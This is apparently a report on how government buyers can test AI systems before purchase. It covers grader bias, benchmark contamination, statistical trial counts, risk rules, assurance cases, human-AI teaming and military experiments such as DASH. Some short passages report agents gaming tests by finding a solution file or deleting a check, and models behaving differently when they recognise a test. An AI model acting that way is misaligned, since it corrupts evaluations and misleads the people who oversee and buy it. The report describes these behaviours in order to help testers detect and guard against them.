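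A model used as a grader applies the same scheme to both bidders, but it may still favour one style of writing. Suppose A writes longer and more confident answers than B, and the grader wrongly passes 16 of A's answers but only 4 of B's. Each model's true total is then 312, or 78%, and A's three-point lead comes entirely from the grader's errors. Running the test again would not reveal this, because the grader would probably make similar mistakes each time.

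Programs that check answers can have faults, like a date checker that would reject a correct answer written as "April 2nd". *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) reports that audits of widely used agent benchmarks often find brittle checkers like this, and incomplete ones that pass work meeting only some of the requirements.

The Network recommends comparing a model grader with human judgments on a representative sample, but gives no typical error rate. Another agency's error rate would be of limited use, because error rates depend on the questions, the marking scheme and the models that wrote the answers. The agency should make the comparison separately for each bidder's answers, since an average error rate could hide the kind of favouritism in the example.

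The agency can also use the sample to correct the score, through a method called prediction-powered inference. The grader passes 82% of A's 400 answers. Suppose caseworkers re-mark a random 100 of those answers and pass 78, while the grader passed 82 of the same 100. The agency subtracts the four-point difference from the overall score and gets 78%. If the caseworkers overturned four passes and no fails, the correction has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so 100 answers are too few to show reliably which of two bidders is better when their scores are three points apart.

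### Tuning and selective reporting

A vendor that knows buyers look at a certain set of coding problems can train its model on thousands of similar ones until the score rises, without using any of the test questions. The model gets better at that kind of problem, but the improvement may not extend to the buyer's work. A vendor can also run many benchmarks and publish only the flattering results.

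CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro gives some idea of how much a test score can mislead a buyer. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and on them V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is:

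p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted these values to the results and converted ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. Opus should therefore succeed about 75% of the time on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time.

The gap between the two assessments doesn't show whether DeepSeek tuned its model to particular benchmarks, published its best results, or cared about different skills. CAISI's suite isn't neutral either, because its result depends on which subjects it includes and on weighting them equally. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's score on the cyber benchmark from a subset of the tasks. A buyer can still copy the main safeguard by setting its tests and their weights before it sees any scores.

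Agents can also exploit faults in a test during the test itself. The Network's examples include agents finding a solution file left in the test environment and deleting a check that their code would have failed. The harness MYSTIC DEPOT requests therefore has to resist gaming by agents as well as vendors. Testers can block internet access where the task doesn't need it and use another model to search the logs for cheating. They need to check a sample of that model's findings by hand, because it can miss cheating or flag honest work.

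### Models that recognise a test

Test questions often look different from real ones. They tend to have tidy grammar, invented names and all the necessary facts in one paragraph, while a real benefits claimant may leave out the date of a letter and ask about two benefits at once. A language model may respond differently when a question looks like a test. For example, a chatbot might tell people to check with a caseworker more often in testing than in service, and the agency would then overestimate how cautious it is.

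Some models write in their reasoning that they appear to be in a test, and testers can search the logs for these remarks. The Network recommends reporting them along with the score. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and the Network calls measuring this unspoken recognition an open line of research. It doesn't estimate how much the problem changes scores, so an agency can't correct for it by simply subtracting points.

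The agency can at least test whether the wording matters. It could take 200 real questions, remove the personal details and rewrite each in the style of an exam. If the chatbot refers 60% of the exam versions to a caseworker but only 35% of the real ones, its behaviour depends heavily on wording, and the agency should rely on the result for the real versions. The comparison doesn't show why the behaviour changed, since tidier grammar alone might have caused it.

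Agents are harder to test this way because any part of the environment can reveal that it is a test. A case officer's mailbox normally holds thousands of messages, so a sandbox mailbox with three looks artificial. Filling it with realistic old messages would help, but the agency would first have to remove personal information from them.

### Benchmarks that do not measure the job

A score can be accurate and repeatable but still irrelevant to the purchase. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond and Opus 4.6 scored 91%, while V4 Pro was two points ahead on another science benchmark. On PortBench, however, V4 Pro was 16 points behind Opus. An agency buying a model to rewrite old software would have seen no reason to prefer Opus if it had relied on the science scores.

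Construct validity is the match between a test and the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recommends defining that ability first and then measuring only that. For example, a multiple-choice exam on benefits law measures knowledge of the rules, but not whether a chatbot detects that a claimant has confused two benefits or requests a missing date. The exam is much easier to mark automatically, and the Network warns that deciding to automate can push testers towards whatever a machine can score.

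A score can also mislead when the test is too easy or too hard. All four models in CAISI's comparison scored between 93% and 96% on one mathematics competition, so that test was of little use for choosing between them. Steunebrink recommends tasks near the limit of what current models can do, written or specified by experts in the field. The right difficulty also depends on the job. If most real questions are easy, a test with only hard ones will exaggerate the difference users would notice between models.

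The agency can check its benchmark with a small pilot. Caseworkers would use each chatbot on real enquiries for a week, review every answer before it goes out, and count how many they had to correct. If the chatbot with the higher benchmark score needs more corrections, the benchmark is probably measuring the wrong thing or leaving out something that matters to the caseworkers.

### Held-back test sets

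Keeping test data from vendors and the public makes contamination and tuning much harder. Freeman and colleagues recommended private test sets in 2024, and that advice has held up well. In CAISI's comparison, for example, a public benchmark looked reassuring while a private one showed a wide gap.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a civilian scheme of July 2026, offers such tests as a shared service. NIST protects the data and models it receives as controlled unclassified information, a category for government information that is sensitive but not secret (NIST, 2026). A public leaderboard will list each model by name, with its scores and their uncertainty.

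AITE can't yet help buyers much. It started with three tests and results from one model, and will add very few of either in its first phase, though NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, and say that a result is not an endorsement. A police force could learn which models found public safety events in NIST's images, but would still have to test the leading ones on images from its own cameras.

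Test questions are hard to keep secret because every test over a vendor's API exposes them to the vendor. Even a vendor that never sees the questions can learn from its scores. If it can submit 50 versions of a model and see each score, it can keep the best one, which will probably have scored a few points too high by luck. An agency can limit the number of attempts and save some questions for a final test of the winner.

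A private set also needs regular maintenance. If the agency extends the appeal period from 30 days to 45, every answer in the key that depends on that rule becomes wrong, including the one for the heating-grant question. The agency also needs to replace leaked questions with ones of similar difficulty, or this year's scores won't be comparable with last year's. Outside companies can write some of the questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on a test from Scale that is meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, but a company that both writes tests and sells AI may have an interest in the results.

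Secrecy also makes mistakes in a test harder to find. Ghosh, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, favour open-source evaluation because outsiders have more trouble scrutinising a test when its methods, code and data are private. If a benchmark is private, a losing bidder may never learn that 15 of its correct answers were marked wrong, whereas anyone who finds a wrong answer in a public benchmark's key can report it.

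An agency can publish the scoring rules and some sample items, as the drone programme could do in its call for bids, so that outsiders can check part of the test without seeing the live questions. A reviewer with no stake in the contract could check the answer key before the test. Once the agency retires a test set, it can publish all of it so that vendors can look for mistakes that may also affect the next set.

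### NIST's guidance on benchmark tests

NIST's main advice on these problems is *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). The initial public draft of January 2026 appears to be the latest version, and the Network still cited it in its own guidance in July. The advice is voluntary and covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff, but also asked procurement specialists for comments. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but accepts that they can't meet every objective.

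According to ExecutiveGov, the draft advises testers to make results comparable, treat internet access as a contamination risk, report confidence intervals, qualify their claims, and record whether a benchmark measures the goal itself or only a proxy. A suitably qualified claim about the two chatbots would be that A scored three points higher on 400 questions about benefits, with a margin of 3.1 points, under the stated prompts and spending limit. The evidence does not support the broader claim that A is the more accurate chatbot.

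An agency that needs to write its own test will get more help from NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026, which sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). Agencies may also get direct help. NIST says that CAISI, which it now calls CAISSI, has an agreement with GSA to support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, GSA's AI platform for federal agencies.

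## How much testing does a given level of risk call for?

Official rules sort AI uses by risk and require testing for the riskier ones, but they generally don't set a pass mark or a number of trials. Buyers have to work these out from the harm a failure would cause and how many failures they could accept.

Three products need very different amounts of evidence: an assistant that drafts letters for staff, a screen that flags benefit claims for possible fraud, and an aid that suggests targets to a military operator.

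### How the rules sort uses by risk

For American civilian agencies, the main rule is M-25-21, which the White House budget office, OMB, issued in April 2025 alongside its memo on buying AI. Under M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including the detection of fraud in government services. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing.

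Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. The tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the impact assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they follow these practices. They must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

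Agencies can avoid the requirements in two main ways. A pilot of limited size and length is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, participants can opt out where possible, and the agency follows the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

An agency that can't inspect the model may test it by querying the service, or by giving its evaluation data to the vendor and collecting the results. Handing over the data risks contamination, which OMB encourages agencies to check for.

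The basic approach has survived a change of administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump versions to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia. However, the Federation of American Scientists has found that agencies and vendors can have trouble telling when in the purchasing process the risk assessments are due.

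American weapons come under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, doesn't need this senior review. Some defensive systems are also exempt, such as an operator-supervised system that protects a crewed ship from incoming missiles.

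Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, even an exempt one, must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, including analysis of unexpected behaviour. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but that waiver doesn't cover testing. Under the directive, testing should be in proportion to the consequences of an unintended engagement. The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it contains no thresholds itself.

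It isn't clear how often the senior review has happened. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense quoted a statement suggesting that no weapon had yet needed the review, but found more recent Pentagon statements ambiguous.

The 2023 text may also be out of date. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update by September 3 and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision compressed testing. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would put requirements for review and verification into law. A Senate panel has since approved rules on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel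 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A programme relying on the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons should therefore check that it still applies.

The UK Ministry of Defence uses one directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), for all its AI, from office software to weapons. Each project team should assess its own risks, including ethical ones, and more senior people decide whether to approve the more serious cases. Testing and other assurance work should be in proportion to the risk. Assessing each project is more flexible than listing risky uses, but two teams could rate similar projects differently.

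The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, but providers choose the thresholds. High-risk systems include those that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or whether to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The testing duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest, so buyers need to check which date their suppliers have to meet.

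| | Drafting assistant | Benefits-fraud screen | Targeting aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Usually not high-impact | Presumed high-impact | Exempt if it is a national security system |
| Directive 3000.09 | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Testing, but no senior review if the operator selects each target |
| JSP 936 | Applies if the ministry uses it, probably as low risk | Applies only if the ministry uses it | Applies, probably as high risk |
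| EU AI Act | Usually not high-risk | Probably high-risk | Excluded if the use is exclusively military |

Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* reports the exemption for national security systems. The exemption may matter less in future because, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), the June memorandum also called for a governance policy for these systems that follows M-25-21 where appropriate.

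A model's class depends on its use. Directive 3000.09 applies to the vehicle detector when it finds targets for a weapon, but not when it runs on an unarmed surveillance drone.

The American rules also differ from each other on human review. A weapon doesn't need senior review if an operator selects each target, while AI can be high-impact under M-25-21 with or without human oversight. OMB's approach is the better guide for planning tests, because a reviewer who approves nearly every suggestion adds little protection. The agency won't know whether that is happening unless it tests the reviewer too.

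### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. With this many trials, a system whose failure rate is p or worse has at most a 5% chance of passing.

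| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

One failure in 299 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The test plan should fix the number of trials and the permitted failures in advance, because extending a test after a failure makes it easier to pass. Suppose testers respond to the failure by running another 174 trials and, if there are no further failures, report one failure in 473. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would then have two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.6%. If the vendor repairs the fault, the repaired version is a new system and the count starts again.

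A test that allows no failures can also reject good products. A system that fails in 0.5% of cases has half the failure rate that a 1% requirement allows, yet it has only about a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A larger test that permits a few failures is fairer to the vendor but costs more.

The arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent. Suppose the drone programme tests its detector on 300 frames from ten flights and finds no failures. Consecutive frames look much alike, so the detector may succeed or fail on a whole flight at once. In the extreme case, the 300 frames amount to only ten trials, which show only that the failure rate is below about 26%. Asking a chatbot one question 300 times has the same problem.

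The trials also have to represent the conditions of use. If a detector fails on 0.1% of trucks in clear weather and 20% in fog, and a tenth of its work is in fog, its overall failure rate is about 2.1%. It would still have about a 74% chance of passing a 299-trial test held entirely in clear weather. More clear-weather trials would only make the estimate for clear weather more precise. To show a failure rate below 1% in each of six combinations of weather and light, the programme needs 299 trials in each, or 1,794 altogether.

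### Setting the pass mark

A buyer can get a target failure rate by dividing the number of failures it could accept in a year by the number of times it will use the system that year. The number it could accept depends partly on how severe the failures are, whether they can be reversed and whether a person reviews the system's output. The figures below are illustrations, not official limits.

The drafting assistant needs the least evidence because staff read and correct each letter before sending it. If experienced staff judge 180 of 200 drafts usable, the score is 90%, give or take about 4 points, which is probably precise enough to decide whether the tool saves time. If none of the 200 drafts reveals another claimant's personal details, the rate of that more serious failure is below about 1.5%. That limit would be much too loose if the agency later sent letters automatically, because no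 one would catch the leaks.

For the fraud screen, the worst common failure is wrongly suspending an honest person's payments. Suppose the agency handles 500,000 honest claims a year and could accept 100 wrongful suspensions. The target is 0.02%, and showing that the screen meets it requires testing about 15,000 honest claims with no wrongful suspensions. If the agency could reliably restore payments within two days, it might accept 500 wrongful suspensions a year. The target would rise to 0.1%, and the number of test claims needed would fall to 2,995. A slow appeal offers less reason to relax the target, because a claimant may miss a rent payment before the appeal succeeds.

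Human review can make the larger test practical. Suppose the screen wrongly flags 2% of honest claims, and a caseworker checks every flag before payments stop. In a test on 15,000 honest claims, caseworkers would review only the 300 or so that the screen flags, because the rest can't lead to a suspension. They should work at their normal speed, with genuine fraud cases mixed in. Investigators then determine whether the claims that the caseworkers decided to suspend were fraudulent.

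A system can pass overall and still fail too often for a smaller group. If 5% of the 15,000 test claims come from people with irregular wages, zero failures among those 750 claims shows only that the group's failure rate is below about 0.4%, which is 20 times the overall target.

Missed fraud needs a separate test and probably a looser pass mark, since the agency can recover some of the money. Records of past investigations mostly cover claims that someone already suspected, so the agency also has to investigate a random sample of claims that the screen didn't flag.

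The targeting aid has the strictest requirement because a strike can't be undone. The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The department also says that minimising failures doesn't mean never engaging targets. A test therefore has to count missed targets as well as wrong ones, because otherwise an aid that suggests no targets would pass.

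Testers have to measure how much an operator's check reduces the risk. If the aid wrongly marks 1% of civilian vehicles as targets and the operator catches 90% of those errors, the combined error rate is 0.1%. But a poor image that misled the aid may also mislead the operator. If the operator catches only half the errors, the rate is 0.5%. An operator's record on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence of how well they catch the aid's errors, so testers should score the operator's final decisions on images that the aid got wrong.

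Field tests cannot verify some targets. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, or more than 16 years at 50 trials a day. Simulation can run that many trials, but its results depend on how closely the simulated scenes match real ones. The buyer may have to restrict the aid to well-tested conditions and combine several kinds of evidence.

The same harness could test all three products, with different test data, scorers and numbers of trials, but a shared pass mark would make no sense. A 5% error rate might be fine for draft letters, but in the fraud screen it could mean 25,000 wrongful suspensions a year. If the agency held the drafting assistant to 0.1%, staff would have to mark at least 2,995 drafts to catch errors they could easily correct at work.

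### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. A buyer can use it to combine test results with other evidence, such as design limits, simulations and operator training. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for DoD programmes on any acquisition route. The team came from CDAO, MITRE (a research organisation) and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

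The framework starts with the main claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The developers divide this into smaller claims and decide what evidence each needs and how reviewers will decide whether to accept it. They then test the system, fix problems, check the fixes and add the results to the case until the relevant stakeholders accept it. After the system is fielded, acceptance depends on continued monitoring and reassessment.

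Part of a case for the targeting aid might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| By day, the aid and its operator wrongly select fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles | No failures in 2,995 independent trials | Operators knew they were in a test |
| The aid makes no suggestions in fog | It stayed silent in 299 foggy scenes | Thin haze may not trigger the cut-off |
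| Operators understand when to distrust the aid | Exercises with known errors | New operators may have less training |

The argument is the reasoning for why the claims together are enough. Here, it would be that the aid will be used only by day and in clear weather, that the first claim covers those conditions, and that the cut-off prevents its use in fog. A reviewer might notice that nothing in the table prevents its use at night. The programme would then have to add a control or run more tests.

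Kapusta and colleagues accept that no system is free of risk, so someone must decide whether the known risks, and the gaps in what people know about them, are acceptable for the mission. They define risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and its likelihood. Their framework sets no limits on either, and it leaves each organisation to choose test methods and assign roles.

The main advantage of a single argument is that it combines work that separate offices usually do alone. Kapusta and colleagues describe a safety board that approves a robot's mechanical parts without realising that manipulated sensor data could make it move dangerously. A security team might miss the same problem because it looks only for familiar software flaws. With a single argument, someone has to explain how the two reviews fit together. Programmes can also reuse existing safety and security documents, which may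 save time. However, Kapusta and colleagues describe the steps only at a high level and accept that programmes will need more detail to apply them.

Critics object that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should instead try to show that it is unsafe. The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board, supports this objection. The aircraft had a safety case, but in his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that it had missed serious dangers, and he partly blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

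Supporters reply that this is a reason to write better cases. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping them but making them shorter, easier to understand and more focused on risk, and renaming them "risk cases". A case can also list the strongest reasons to doubt each claim and the evidence that would make the buyer reject it. Without a written argument, the same assumptions could still influence the decision but would be harder for a reviewer to find.

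The reply is convincing only if someone has the time and authority to challenge the case. Kapusta and colleagues require a review, but the developers set its protocols and keep working until stakeholders accept the main claim. That can lead to the same problem as adding trials until a system passes. A buyer can reduce the risk by fixing the grounds for rejection before testing starts and requiring the case to include every failed test and what the developers changed afterwards.

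## How are operators, failing networks and physical ranges brought into the test?

A system built on a good model can still perform poorly, because the model's answers pass through other equipment, a radio link and a person before anyone acts on them. Suppose the vehicle detector finds 95% of trucks, and the mapping software puts 95% of those in the right place. The link delivers 90% of the reports in time, and the analyst responds correctly to 90% of the reports that arrive. If these failures are independent, the system handles only about 73% of trucks correctly (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90). Improving the detector to 99% would raise the total to 76%, while improving the link to 99% would raise it to 80%. A buyer who tested only the detector could easily spend money on the wrong part.

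Testers find these losses by adding operators, poor communications and real hardware to the test. Each addition makes a trial slower and more expensive, so testers usually add them in stages.

### Comparing people, AI and the two together

To make the comparison that MYSTIC DEPOT requests, testers of a vehicle detector that helps analysts warn convoys might measure the following:

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
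|---|---|---|---|
| Mission result | Convoys warned in time | Trucks reported in time | Convoys warned in time |
| Time | From a truck's appearance to the warning | From the frame to the detection | From a truck's appearance to the warning |
| Errors | Missed trucks, false warnings | Missed trucks, false detections | AI errors that analysts let through, and new errors of their own |
| Workload | Analysts' ratings, or speed on a second task | Doesn't apply | The same as for people alone |
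| Over-reliance | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Share of the AI's errors that analysts accept |

Operators can rate mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and other aspects of their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a common questionnaire. Testers can also give operators a small second task, such as answering radio calls. Slower replies suggest that the main task is taking more of their attention.

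*From Text to Trust* (2025), a study of people using AI advice, defines over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people go along with. Under-reliance is the share of its right answers that people depart from. When each question has only two possible answers, these rates determine how accurate the pair is:

accuracy of the pair = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

Here a is the AI's accuracy, u is under-reliance and o is over-reliance. Suppose the AI judges whether each of 1,000 video clips shows a truck, and gets 900 right (a = 90%). Analysts overrule 90 of the 900 correct answers (u = 10%) and accept 60 of the 100 wrong ones (o = 60%). Together, the analysts and the AI get 810 + 40 = 850 right, or 85%, which is worse than the AI's 90% alone.

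The analysts improve on the AI only if they correct more answers than they make wrong. If they still catch 40 of its 100 mistakes, they must overrule fewer than 40 of its 900 right answers, or about 4%. If the AI is 99% accurate and they catch the same share of its mistakes, the limit falls to about 0.4%.

### When the pair does worse than the AI

In a randomised study of medical chatbots, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the underlying condition and decide what to do. Some used a language model, while a control group used other sources. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group.

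The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the model incomplete or wrong information, according to Nature Asia (2026). The models' answers also sometimes misled people. Existing benchmarks and simulated conversations did not predict these problems. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old now, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts, so the gap may have narrowed. An agency buying a benefits chatbot should still test it with real claimants, who may leave out facts as these participants did.

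The result is not unusual. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks. In one example, the AI was 73% accurate, the pair 69% and the person alone 55%. Whether that pair counts as a success depends on the alternative. If the law requires a person to decide, the alternative is the person alone, and adding the AI raises accuracy by 14 percentage points.

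When the AI is wrong, operators can also do worse with it than without it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked people to judge whether two photographs showed the same face, as a border officer might. The AI was 92.9% accurate. In the first experiment, its advice improved people's average score, but not beyond the AI's own. When the advice was wrong, they scored lower than they did with no advice. In a later experiment, showing people the AI's similarity rating for the two faces raised their average score by about one point but did not help them catch the AI's mistakes.

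The participants were students and online volunteers, so border officers might do better. The first experiment also had only 14 face pairs with wrong advice, and any test of an accurate AI will have the same shortage of errors. Testers can add errors, but too many will make operators more suspicious than they would be in service.

Teamwork may be a bigger difficulty than the AI's skill. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams outperformed teams with an "AI" member, even though a human expert was secretly controlling the AI. The difference was not significant on easy tasks, and hard tasks seemed to hurt the mixed teams most. A test with only easy scenarios could therefore miss a teamwork problem.

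### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force tried this kind of comparison in 2025 with three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, companies and a military software team built tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during combat. The first two lasted two weeks each.

In DASH 1, battle managers first worked through a simulated combat scenario without AI, then similar scenarios with the new tools. An Air Force account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that average decision time fell seven-fold. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par" with human ones. The crews had already practised once before they used the tools, which probably explains some of the gain, but not all of it. A second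 unaided run at the end would have helped measure the effect of practice.

| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Working out which actions are possible against a target or other object | Matching weapons to targets | Building longer plans across air, space, cyber and other domains |
| Software teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Speed | Decisions seven times faster with AI | AI recommendations in under 10 seconds | AI plans in under a minute; people took about 19 minutes |
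| Quality | AI errors on par with people's | AI accuracy on par with people's | Best tool's plans 97% valid; people's 48% |

Officials gave different accounts of how good the DASH 2 plans were. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the software was about as accurate as people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, as saying the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He said the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Claude explained in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that one kind of error was choosing an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day.

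Both statements could be true, because people under pressure also make many faulty plans. But even if the software is as accurate as people, it can create far more checking because it produces far more plans. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. The official account also mentions an algorithm whose recommendations were 70% valid and would have been more than 90% valid after one adjustment. At 70%, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid, and it takes an expert to find errors as subtle as the wrong sensor for the weather.

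The figures for DASH 3, which look much better, compare the best tool with the typical human result. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* doesn't give the other tools' validity rates. Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the company behind the best tool had carefully reformatted the briefing material for its software. The human participants were mostly trained in air operations, and the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

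DASH 3 also did not establish whether the tools could handle the weather problem that Claude had described. The simulation could not fully model weather, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. A tool that scored 97% in this simulation could still choose the wrong sensor for cloudy conditions.

The biggest gap in the published results concerns the quality of the final decisions people made with the AI. The quality figures mostly describe the software's own plans. Researchers also collected workload data, but the public accounts include no workload scores.

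The experiments continued in 2026. Host (2026) reports in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* that early results from a follow-on in May again showed faster decisions, with the analysis still under way in July. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes a later DASH that used government-owned software to let testers swap competing vendors' tools and score runs with and without them in real time. That brings the experiments closer to a reusable harness, although Henley gives no performance figures.

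### Imitating a failing network

Military users often have to work with denied, degraded, intermittent or limited communications (DDIL). A harness can imitate these conditions with a network emulator, a program or device that handles every message between two parts of the system. It can delay or drop messages, limit the data rate or cut the connection. Linux includes a free tool for this, netem, so the basic method is cheap.

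The harness varies the network link on a written schedule so that the test is repeatable. For example, the link might work normally for one minute, delay messages by two seconds and lose 5% of them for the next minute, then fail for 30 seconds before it recovers. Testers can run every bidder's system through the same schedule. They can also record the delays and losses on a real radio link during an exercise and replay them in the laboratory.

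The pattern of message losses matters as well as the average rate. If the link drops every tenth message, the analyst may hardly notice, because the detector reports the same truck many times. A six-second outage every minute also removes a tenth of the messages, but a truck travelling at 15 metres per second moves 90 metres during each outage.

The harness records when each message was sent, whether and when it arrived, and the emulator's settings at the time. The clocks on all the computers have to agree, or the measured delays will be wrong. The harness should also save the detector's output on the drone, so that testers can distinguish a truck the detector missed from one whose report never arrived. It also records how old each displayed position was and whether the analyst realised it was out of date. After the link recovers, it measures how long the display takes to catch up and checks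 whether old reports appear as new ones.

The effect of a failing network on the AI depends partly on where the AI runs. A detector on board a drone can keep finding trucks during an outage, but one in a distant data centre receives no video. On a slow link, the drone may have to compress its video so heavily that the frames no longer resemble the training images, a form of distribution shift.

An emulator reproduces what jamming does to messages, but a real jammer may also disrupt the drone's satellite navigation. Testers need other equipment, and eventually a live test, to find out how the whole aircraft responds.

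### From recordings to a live range

Testers usually begin with recorded data, which are cheap and the same for every bidder. However, a recording doesn't change in response to what the system does. A real drone might turn for a closer look after finding a truck, but recorded footage continues along the original flight path.

In a simulation, the drone's actions change what it sees next. Testers can run the product's actual software on ordinary computers, feed it artificial camera images and let its commands steer a simulated drone. They can repeat this thousands of times and include crashes that would be too dangerous to stage.

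The next step, hardware-in-the-loop testing, runs the drone's real computer in a laboratory with simulated surroundings. This can reveal faults in timing or cooling. For example, if an office computer processes 30 frames a second but the drone's computer processes only five, a truck moving at 15 metres per second travels three metres between frames instead of half a metre, and the tracking software may lose it.

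Finally, the drone flies on a physical range, with real wind, dust and radio interference. Trackers on the trucks record their true positions for scoring. Testers can also send simulated threats, such as a missile launcher, to a real aircraft's systems so that the crew can respond to them. When a live test reveals a fault, the team tries to reproduce it in the simulator, repairs it and repeats the earlier stages before flying again.

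The X-62A, a modified F-16, shows how few live tests there can be compared with simulated runs. In August 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA held simulated dogfights between AI pilots. The winner, built by Heron Systems, had completed about four billion simulations, and it beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The simulator gave it perfect information about its opponent's position, which real sensors can't provide.

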